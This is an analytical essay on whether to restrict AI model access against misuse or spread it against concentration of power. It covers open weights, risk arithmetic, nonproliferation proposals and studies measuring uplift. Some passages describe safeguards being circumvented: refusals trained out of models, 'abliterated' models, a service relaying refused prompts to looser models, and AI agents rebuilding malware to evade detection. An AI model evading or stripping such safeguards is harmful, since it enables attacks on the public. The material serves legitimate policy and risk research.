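# Restricting access to AI against misuse, or spreading it against concentration of power

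## The two remedies and why they conflict

People who worry about powerful artificial intelligence disagree about who should have it. Some mainly fear that criminals, terrorists or hostile groups will misuse AI to cause harm. They tend to favour limiting the most capable systems to a few holders and screening the people who use them. Others mainly fear a concentration of power in which a small group of companies or governments gains control that nobody else can check. They tend to favour spreading the technology to many independent holders.

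These policies work against each other. Restricting access to AI requires someone to decide who gets it, which gives them power over everyone they exclude. Distributing it widely avoids this, but then nobody can cut off a user who is planning an attack.

### Weights, closed models and open-weight models

An AI model like those behind chatbots consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power. Running it takes far less, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run it without the developer's help or knowledge.

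A developer with a finished model therefore has to decide whether to release its weights. Some developers keep them private, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI does with the models behind ChatGPT. Users of these closed models send requests to a service the developer controls, so the developer can refuse a request, record it or close the account it came from. The developer can also limit access to people and organisations that it or a government has approved, which is known as gated access.

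Other developers publish the weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, describes these models as ones that anyone can download and modify, sometimes on specialised hardware and sometimes on a personal device. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* reserves the stricter term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code.

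A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have already copied. Advocates of restriction see this as the best reason for caution, while advocates of diffusion see it as much of the appeal, because nobody can later take the model away from them.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The two policies rest on different ideas of where danger comes from. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that analysts tended to sort AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident happens when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the street. Misuse happens when a person uses a working system unethically, most clearly out of malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to add a third category, structure, which covers the environment and incentives that a technology creates. Structural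 harm can occur even if nobody is malicious and nothing malfunctions.

One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War. According to a prominent but still debated account of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to bring on a war that few of them wanted, even though the trains worked as designed. Another example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the car to brake. But engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, at a time when a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More skilled engineers would have helped,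 but they would have worked under the same pressure.

Preventing accidents involves making engineers more careful or competent, while preventing misuse involves changing a malicious person's motives, incentives or access. A developer can do little about strangers' motives but does control access, so someone who puts misuse first will soon favor restricting it by keeping the weights private, checking who the users are, and refusing dangerous requests.

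The structural view assumes that changing one person's behaviour often has little effect on the level of risk. If one company has sole control of a very powerful model, replacing its chief executive with a better one does not remove the danger, because the successor holds the same unchecked position. Giving other people the capability might remove it, and so a structural worry about power becomes an argument for diffusion.

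Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not take that last step, and instead recommended collective norms and institutions. They mentioned monopolistic markets as a possible structural harm, but they also asked whether AI produces "dual-use" capabilities (useful for both peaceful and harmful ends) that spread too easily. On their account, the spread of these capabilities can itself be a structural danger, so someone who accepts their whole analysis can still favour restricting access.

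### From OpenAI's founding to GPT-2

OpenAI began on the side of diffusion. Its founding announcement of December 2015 described a non-profit company that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world (OpenAI, 2015). The founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", which left room for a limit from the start. OpenAI's site now omits "safely", but the original wording survives in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), which copied it on the day of the announcement, and in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015).

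Elon Musk, one of the company's first co-chairs, argued in an interview that year that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", because then no person or small group would have AI superpowers. He was offering wide access as a remedy for both misuse and concentration of power. Some people who worried about AI safety disagreed, and *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) described a year of argument both inside and outside the safety community.

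The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), knew of no earlier academic work directly on the question. He judged openness by its effect on two problems. The control problem is how to build advanced AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people such AI empowers to use it for the common good.

Bostrom's central argument concerns competition. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them stay close to the front. Suppose a control mechanism takes six months to build after the AI itself works. A developer with a long lead can build it and stay ahead, but one with rivals close behind may have to give up its lead, and if the field is large enough, at least one rival will probably go ahead without the mechanism. The same applies to any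 safety measure that makes a system slower or weaker. Close competition therefore makes the control problem worse, but it also eases part of the political problem by making it hard for one developer to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI.

Bostrom thought openness would solve only part of the political problem. It also makes the world less likely to end up with a single coordinated decision-making body at the top, and he thought the lack of one could be catastrophic. His example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and prohibitively expensive to defend against. If many independent actors had the necessary biotechnology, he expected that someone would eventually release it, whether by accident, as blackmail, in war or out of apocalyptic conviction. He tentatively concluded that, judged by existential risk, openness seemed to make the political problem worse overall, though he welcomed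 openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals.

Bostrom also noticed a difficulty with being open now and closed later. A developer who did this would get the early benefits of openness and avoid the later drawbacks, but a policy that can be reversed is not a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. The permanence of open weights is an advantage here. Bostrom was writing about scientific papers and source code, though, and open weights share more, because whoever downloads a model also receives the product of its training without having paid for the computing power.

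OpenAI had changed its practice by February 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, citing concerns about malicious applications. Some researchers supported the decision. Others criticized it harshly, and one critic suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way of creating hype. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) used the dispute to explain the general trade-off. They wrote that open publication may help malicious users, while restriction may give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control.

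Whittlestone and Ovadya suspected that most of the disagreement comes from beliefs about facts, and less of it from basic values. People differ over how large each danger is. They also differ over whether restriction works, since another group may soon develop and release the same thing, though even a delay can help if defenders use it to prepare. And they differ over whether far more dangerous systems are coming soon, which would be a reason to build release procedures early. Whittlestone and Ovadya also thought that legitimate institutions for making release decisions could reduce the concentration of power that restriction causes, by stopping laboratories from citing misuse as an excuse to keep their advances to themselves.

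### The open letter of July 2026

That suspicion about motives returned in the summer of 2026, with much more money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* traces the renewed dispute to Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered responses including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it suspected of illicit distillation (training one model on another's outputs). On 24 July, a group of companies published an open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026).

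The letter had 25 signatories that day, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. The number of signatories was about 50 on 27 July (Raymond, 2026, *OpenAIやGoogle、「オープンウェイトAI規制反対」の共同書簡に署名 Anthropicだけ参加見送り*) and 235 on 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Microsoft reported more than 270 as of 3 August.

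Much of the letter is about commerce. The signatories argue that open weights widen access, because a start-up, university or public body can build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They also argue that open weights strengthen competition among model developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications, which keeps the gains from AI out of "a few hands". Customers gain control too, they say, because an organisation that runs its own copy keeps its data and cannot become locked into one supplier. There is some evidence that the market is concentrated, as *Open-weight AI* (2026), an article for the World Economic Forum, attributes roughly 88 per cent of American companies' use of AI models through programming interfaces to three providers. Its author works for Reflection, which signed the letter.

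The argument about defence bears most directly on misuse. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and that relying on a handful of them creates single points of failure. They also say open-source software has shown that transparency can be more secure than secrecy.

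The comparison with software is weaker than it looks, because a programmer can read source code line by line and propose a correction, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights that way. A developer who finds a flaw in a published model also cannot repair the copies other people hold. Outside researchers still learn things from open weights that they could not learn from a closed service.

The signatories also say little about governments. They worry about dependence on a few suppliers. The Cato Institute adds the political argument that open models can guard against a top-down system in which a government interferes with access to information or services.

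### Amodei's reply

Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, had accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied in a statement the company published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He fears two scenarios. In the one that worries him most, an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States has and uses it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers China the most capable candidate, though not the only one. He argued that it does not matter whether such a model has open weights, since the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to an army and a security ministry. In the other scenario, people misuse powerful models for cyberattacks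 or biological attacks, or the models have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals their makers did not intend. Here he thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a release. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

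Amodei proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should refuse to sell powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise permit.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should pass through mandatory safety testing before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. To be effective the testing would have to be global and include China.

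He agreed with the signatories that open weights expand access, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also agreed that distillation should be dealt with through targeted legal and commercial rules. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gave biology as a likely counterexample. The signatories' own claims were slightly more cautious. They wrote that openness "may" be among the most important paths to safety, and that defenders need comparable models, which is a weaker claim than saying broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

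The two sides are closer on a ban than the publicity implied. They disagree more about testing. A mandatory test does nothing unless failing it has consequences, and for an open-weight model the obvious consequence is that the developer may not publish the weights, or may not publish them yet. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models as a category, but under his proposal the most capable ones would still have to pass a test before release. He says that test results should settle how risky open models are. Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* reports that his colleague Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, has said they carry "more risk by definition", which is hard to reconcile with leaving the question to testing.

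Amodei's main fear is also a fear of concentrated power. He wants to deny chips to a state that might dominate others, while the signatories want to reduce the power of a few suppliers, several of them American. The two sides therefore don't divide neatly into one that cares about misuse and one that cares about power. People who fear concentration can end up supporting restriction if it would keep AI from the holder they fear most. Both positions also serve commercial interests, so the presence of such an interest doesn't show which arguments are honest. The newsletter essay *Cui Bono* points out that chip controls and action against distillation would protect Anthropic's investment in its models, and that wide deployment of open models benefits the companies that sell the infrastructure for it.

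### What would settle the dispute

The case for restricting access depends largely on how much open release adds to the harm attackers can already do. If a determined person can get the same help from published literature or a model already in circulation, withholding new weights has large downsides and protects almost nobody. It also matters how long a restriction lasts. If competitors get round it within months, it does little more than give people time to prepare defences. A restriction that holds for years protects people for longer, but it also leaves whoever controls access in charge for longer.

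It therefore matters who the gatekeeper is. A company that decides alone which customers may use its best model has a different kind of power from a public body that must publish its reasons and hear appeals. A government that can exclude its critics has a worse kind than either. Diffusion removes the need to trust any of them, provided that the many holders check one another. Musk assumed they would, but Bostrom doubted it, partly because systems built from the same open code may share the same faults.

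Giving attackers and defenders the same model favours attackers if an attack takes little effort and the protection against it takes years, but not if defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses first. The signatories of the July letter reasoned from cybersecurity and Amodei from biology, and both could be right about their own example.

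## Why the risk of misuse grows with the number of people who have access

The argument for restricting access to AI models concerns the very few users who might want to kill large numbers of people. A small group of users probably includes no such person, but the chance that it includes one rises as the group grows.

### The counting argument

Suppose that N people have access to a model that could help someone cause mass harm. Each of them has the same probability p of attempting it in a given year, whatever the others do, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. The chance that a particular person causes a disaster that year is ps, so the chance that nobody does is (1 − ps)^N. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore:

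1 − (1 − ps)^N

The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured p or s. The starting value for p is one in 10 million a year.

| People with access (N) | Yearly chance that a person tries (p) | Chance that an attempt succeeds (s) | Yearly chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 100% | 0.01% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 100% | 63% |
| 10 million, after screening | 1 in 100 million | 100% | 9.5% |
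| 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1% | about 1% |

While the risk of misuse is small, it roughly equals N × p × s, where N is the number of people with access, p is the chance that any one of them attempts misuse, and s is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Doubling the number of users therefore roughly doubles the risk, and cutting any of the three numbers by the same proportion reduces it by about the same amount. Gated access lowers N, identity checks lower p, and a model that refuses dangerous requests lowers s. A developer who publishes the weights loses all three safeguards, since people who download the model can also remove its refusals.

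Screening helps less when the number of users is very large. With a billion users and the same p, about 100 people would try each year. A screen that stopped nine out of ten would leave about ten attempts, and if every attempt succeeded, a disaster would still be almost certain.

Even a low yearly risk adds up. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster within 50 years is about 40 per cent. In Sotos's (2017) model of civilisations with advanced biotechnology, only one in 10^24 survives 80 times as long as it takes for half of them to die out.

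### How one developer can decide for everyone

Similar arithmetic applies to developers deciding whether to publish, even if all of them mean well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of agents who can each take an action that affects everyone. Each agent wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but must rely on an estimate of its value that may be too high or too low. If they all act on their own judgement, the most optimistic agent decides for the group. This unilateralist's curse resembles an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the value of the goods.

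In their worked example, the action is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the agents' errors in estimating that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. With four agents, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50 per cent.

Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. They didn't discuss model weights, but releasing weights has the same structure. If five laboratories have models of similar ability and four keep their weights private, the fifth can still give that ability to everyone by releasing its own. When an action is reversible, the main loss from a mistake is the effort of undoing it, but a mistaken release of weights is permanent.

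As a remedy, they propose that each agent be more reluctant to act than its own estimate would suggest. The agents could take a majority vote, for example, or each could demand a larger expected benefit before acting. Obeying a shared law also works, but only among the agents it covers. If every developer defers to its own government, the most optimistic government decides for the world. That supports Amodei's view that mandatory testing would have to be global.

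The unilateralist's curse also applies when any member of a group can block an action. The most pessimistic member then decides, so requiring several regulators to all approve each release would lead to too few releases.

Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, and he would probably have stayed silent if he had deferred to colleagues with the same clearance. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, cites against them their admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer this objection by suggesting that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. They add that earlier scholars may have deferred too much to authority, in which case some extra unilateral action did good even though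 the curse is real.

The case of *The Progressive* is closer to the dispute over AI. In the late 1970s the magazine's staff worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the result, because they believed that secrecy concentrated power in a security elite that set nuclear policy without public scrutiny. Publishing it also helped any country that wanted the bomb.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

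In 2017, Bostrom used a cheap, lethal microorganism to argue against openness. He generalised the point in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

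In this "easy nukes" scenario, secrecy fails because other physicists make the same discovery, and before long any inventive science student can build a bomb. Governments cannot get rid of the materials, which are glass, metal and batteries. Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for extortion, because of delusions or just to see what would happen. Nobody knew in advance that nuclear weapons would be hard to make, and he thinks humanity was lucky that they were.

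His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He sets the bar for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

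- States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something highly illegal.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

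A technology can be this dangerous even if it is harder to make than the imaginary bomb. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years.

Bostrom is also more pessimistic about reducing the number of dangerous people than the table above suggests. In the formula, halving p roughly halves a small risk. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know whether a future weapon would need one willing user to devastate civilisation or thousands of them, and halving the number of willing people helps only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one.

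Bostrom therefore looks to two remedies that would work against a wide range of threats. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts to prepare a mass attack. He describes a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to compel every state to cooperate, since one country that refused to police its citizens could endanger all the others. He notes that a single dominant superpower could in theory do this.

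Both remedies centralise power far more than a licensing scheme for AI models would. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. Stronger states could also make war worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. He suggests that a surveillance system could require the permission of several independent parties to run, but he doesn't say whether the world should build one.

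He also mentions narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service instead of selling synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. A closed AI model works in much the same way.

### The nonproliferation proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a more limited plan. They want to keep dangerous AI capabilities away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. They model the plan on controls over nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and divide it into three parts.

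*Compute security* means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers. Sellers would need a licence that named each recipient, buyers would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were in their recorded locations. Chips could also report their location and stop working unless they were regularly reauthorised.

*Information security* means protecting model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. Hendrycks and colleagues aim to stop terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. They think keeping out the most capable states would take years and drive away foreign researchers whom American companies need. They believe publicly releasing weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use such weapons. Once public,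 the weights are "irreversibly proliferated". They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

*AI security* covers models that people use through a service. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests, filter their inputs and outputs, and let governments test these safeguards. They would also check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get capabilities that an anonymous user could not. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer legal liability to licensing for developers, because good safeguards change too quickly for most agencies to keep up.

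Of these measures, the ban on releasing certain weights conflicts most directly with spreading access to AI. Chip controls can stop a small group from training a leading model, but running one takes far less hardware, so the controls protect much less once someone has published the weights.

Hendrycks and colleagues would restrict only technologies that favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They say technologies that favour defenders should spread widely. They also reject a single American project with a monopoly on the most advanced AI, partly because China would probably try to sabotage it. Their proposal would leave several powerful states with advanced AI and deny it to small violent groups. That eases the fear that one country will dominate, but it does little for citizens who fear their own government. They present nonproliferation as a temporary measure to give governments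 time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

### Testing the assumptions

The counting argument is much better at showing that risk grows with access than at showing how large the risk is. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. But if only one person in 10 billion tried each year, the 63 per cent in the table would fall to 0.1 per cent. The share of people who would try also depends on the kind of harm, since many more are willing to extort money by hacking than to start a pandemic. Torres (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, compares two imaginary worlds, and the one with fewer weapons and less access to them is the riskier, because risk depends on the people as well as the tools.

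The formula also uses the same p for everyone, but a small number of people account for most of the danger. If those people already have access, another million ordinary users add little risk. A gatekeeper could safely admit almost everyone else if it could identify the dangerous people, but otherwise it has to turn away many harmless people too.

People also do not act independently. If 10,000 people belong to groups of ten that act together, they behave more like 1,000 separate actors. This lowers the chance of at least one attack, though a group may be more capable than a lone attacker. After a first attack, imitators may follow and governments will probably tighten security. Both change the risk of a second attack much more than the risk of the first.

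A more serious challenge is that wider access also helps defenders, so s may fall as N rises. For the risk to stay level while access grows from 1,000 people to 10 million, N × s must stay constant, so attempts must become 10,000 times less likely to succeed. That is conceivable in software, where one repair can protect every user who installs it, but harder to imagine for a new pathogen, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than the pathogen takes to spread.

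Finally, most attacks need more than information. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought nuclear and biological weapons, but its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people. Montague (2023) argues that only a large and distinctive research programme could produce a biological agent capable of very great harm. He considers it better for intelligence agencies to look for traces of such a programme than to restrict large numbers of people who work in biotechnology.

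If Montague is right, the biological risk comes from people who have the materials, the laboratory and the practical skill, and lack only information the model can provide, so counting everyone who can open a chatbot greatly overstates it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI to enlarge that group by guiding people step by step through work that used to require experts. The group is already larger for cyberattacks, because an attacker needs little besides a computer and the knowledge of how to break in.

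## How much open release adds to misuse

Researchers have tried to measure how much more harm people could do with a model whose weights are published than with search engines, textbooks or a closed model. They have looked mainly at cyberattacks and biological weapons. The effects measured so far are small, but the models tested date from 2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

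The developer of a closed model can refuse requests, close accounts and fix a weakness for every user at once. A case from May 2026 shows both the use and the limits of these controls. Anthropic's biological filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) reports that an intermediary service had been getting round Anthropic's regional restrictions and passing refused prompts to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities.

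Closed developers also make mistakes. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on traffic from its human feedback contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had this unfiltered access.

A developer who publishes the weights gives up nearly all of these controls. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the developer can still ask distributors to stop offering the weights, or ask the companies that host the model to watch for abuse, but that neither step affects a copy on a private machine.

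An attacker who wants a model without refusals doesn't need to know how to train them away. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals someone has removed.

### Marginal risk, step by step

All this shows that open weights are harder to control, but not how much extra harm results. Kapoor and colleagues call that extra harm the marginal risk, and they propose six steps for assessing it:

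1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever the models add.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Six of the seven earlier misuse studies checked against these steps were incomplete. None of the six could therefore establish on its own that open models increase the danger, though the omissions did not make the studies wrong.

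Kapoor and colleagues use the automated search for software flaws as their worked example for cybersecurity. The possible attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they have long had tools such as "fuzzers", which feed a program unexpected input until something breaks. Defenders use the same tools, protect their systems in several layers and pay outsiders to report flaws. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find flaws. They also doubted that a closed service could reliably detect such attempts, since security staff routinely look for flaws too. Defenders could add language models to their own tools, and they have better access to the systems they protect than attackers do. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the marginal risk to be low.

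That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that more capable models would not change the balance dramatically. The assumption looks weaker now. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals who ran campaigns against many victims that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. They used closed models, but an equally capable open model could give the same help, with no account to ban.

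Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. They found that open release had added a great deal of harm and that good defences were hard to find. Photo-editing software already made such images possible, but open image models let people with no special skill produce them in large numbers, and users could adapt a model to depict a particular person. Many of these models ran on an ordinary laptop, and victims had already come forward.

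In biology, one threat is that a person with little training makes a known virus. Much of the necessary information is already on the internet, and Kapoor and colleagues cite two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to it. Existing defences include screening of synthetic DNA orders by suppliers. If an attack succeeded, defenders would struggle to respond quickly. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the fourth step, the evidence that a model makes such a person more likely to succeed.

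### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in about five years. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. That reveals little about what a determined attacker could do with the model, because the attacker will remove the refusals. To simulate such an attacker before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained copies of gpt-oss to comply with every request and to perform as well as possible in biology or hacking, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the ability to train a comparable model from scratch.

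They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Refusals fell to almost zero with little loss of general ability. The biology results were as follows:

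| Test | Altered gpt-oss against o3 | Altered gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Significantly better |

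SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average, the altered model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser. It never beat o3 at hacking, and no model could break through a simulated computer network without hints. Extra training in hacking helped little, because most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management.

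Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training that they did not give the rival open models, so their comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But they used limited training data and simple tools, so a resourceful attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

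They also looked at leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data, a safeguard that might still work after a model is published. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. This mild cut made no visible difference, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the halving.

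The bigger difficulty is the standard of comparison. Suppose each of ten releases scores three points above the best open model before it. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, but the tenth model scores 30 points above the original baseline. Wallace and colleagues recognised this problem and urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call OpenAI's baseline a moving target and object that the company made the decision without external oversight. They add that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests.

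### Novices in a laboratory

A model can answer questions about biology and still be of little use to someone doing laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

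The main measure was how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain a difference that small.

AI may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Of the people with AI, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also tended to get further through each task, even when they didn't finish. Pooling the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4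 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success anything from somewhat less likely to more than twice as likely.

The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice would struggle to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models ran without their safety filters, so the trial is more relevant to open weights than a test of an ordinary closed service would be.

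But the trial used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. Anthropic says its 2025 models were clearly well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but that it can no longer give that assurance for its current ones. The trial also provided a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

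Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, dispute that novices can be safely ignored because they lack hands-on skill. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One bomb-maker is weak evidence about viruses, but the trial partly supports them, because more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to grow cells, which was thought to require skills learned from a mentor.

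### Misuse on the record

Most of the detailed reports of real misuse here concern closed models, although such reports might seem a better guide than experiments. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a large extortion operation that used the company's coding tool, and ransomware sold by a criminal with only basic coding skills. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, it had seen every class of attacker it investigated adopt this approach. One Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organisations and had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

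The five biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are more ambiguous, because the people involved were working scientists and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters limited the researcher to its weaker models. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The trial of novices did not measure how much a model helps trained scientists with laboratories, the group that matters most on Montague's view of biological risk.

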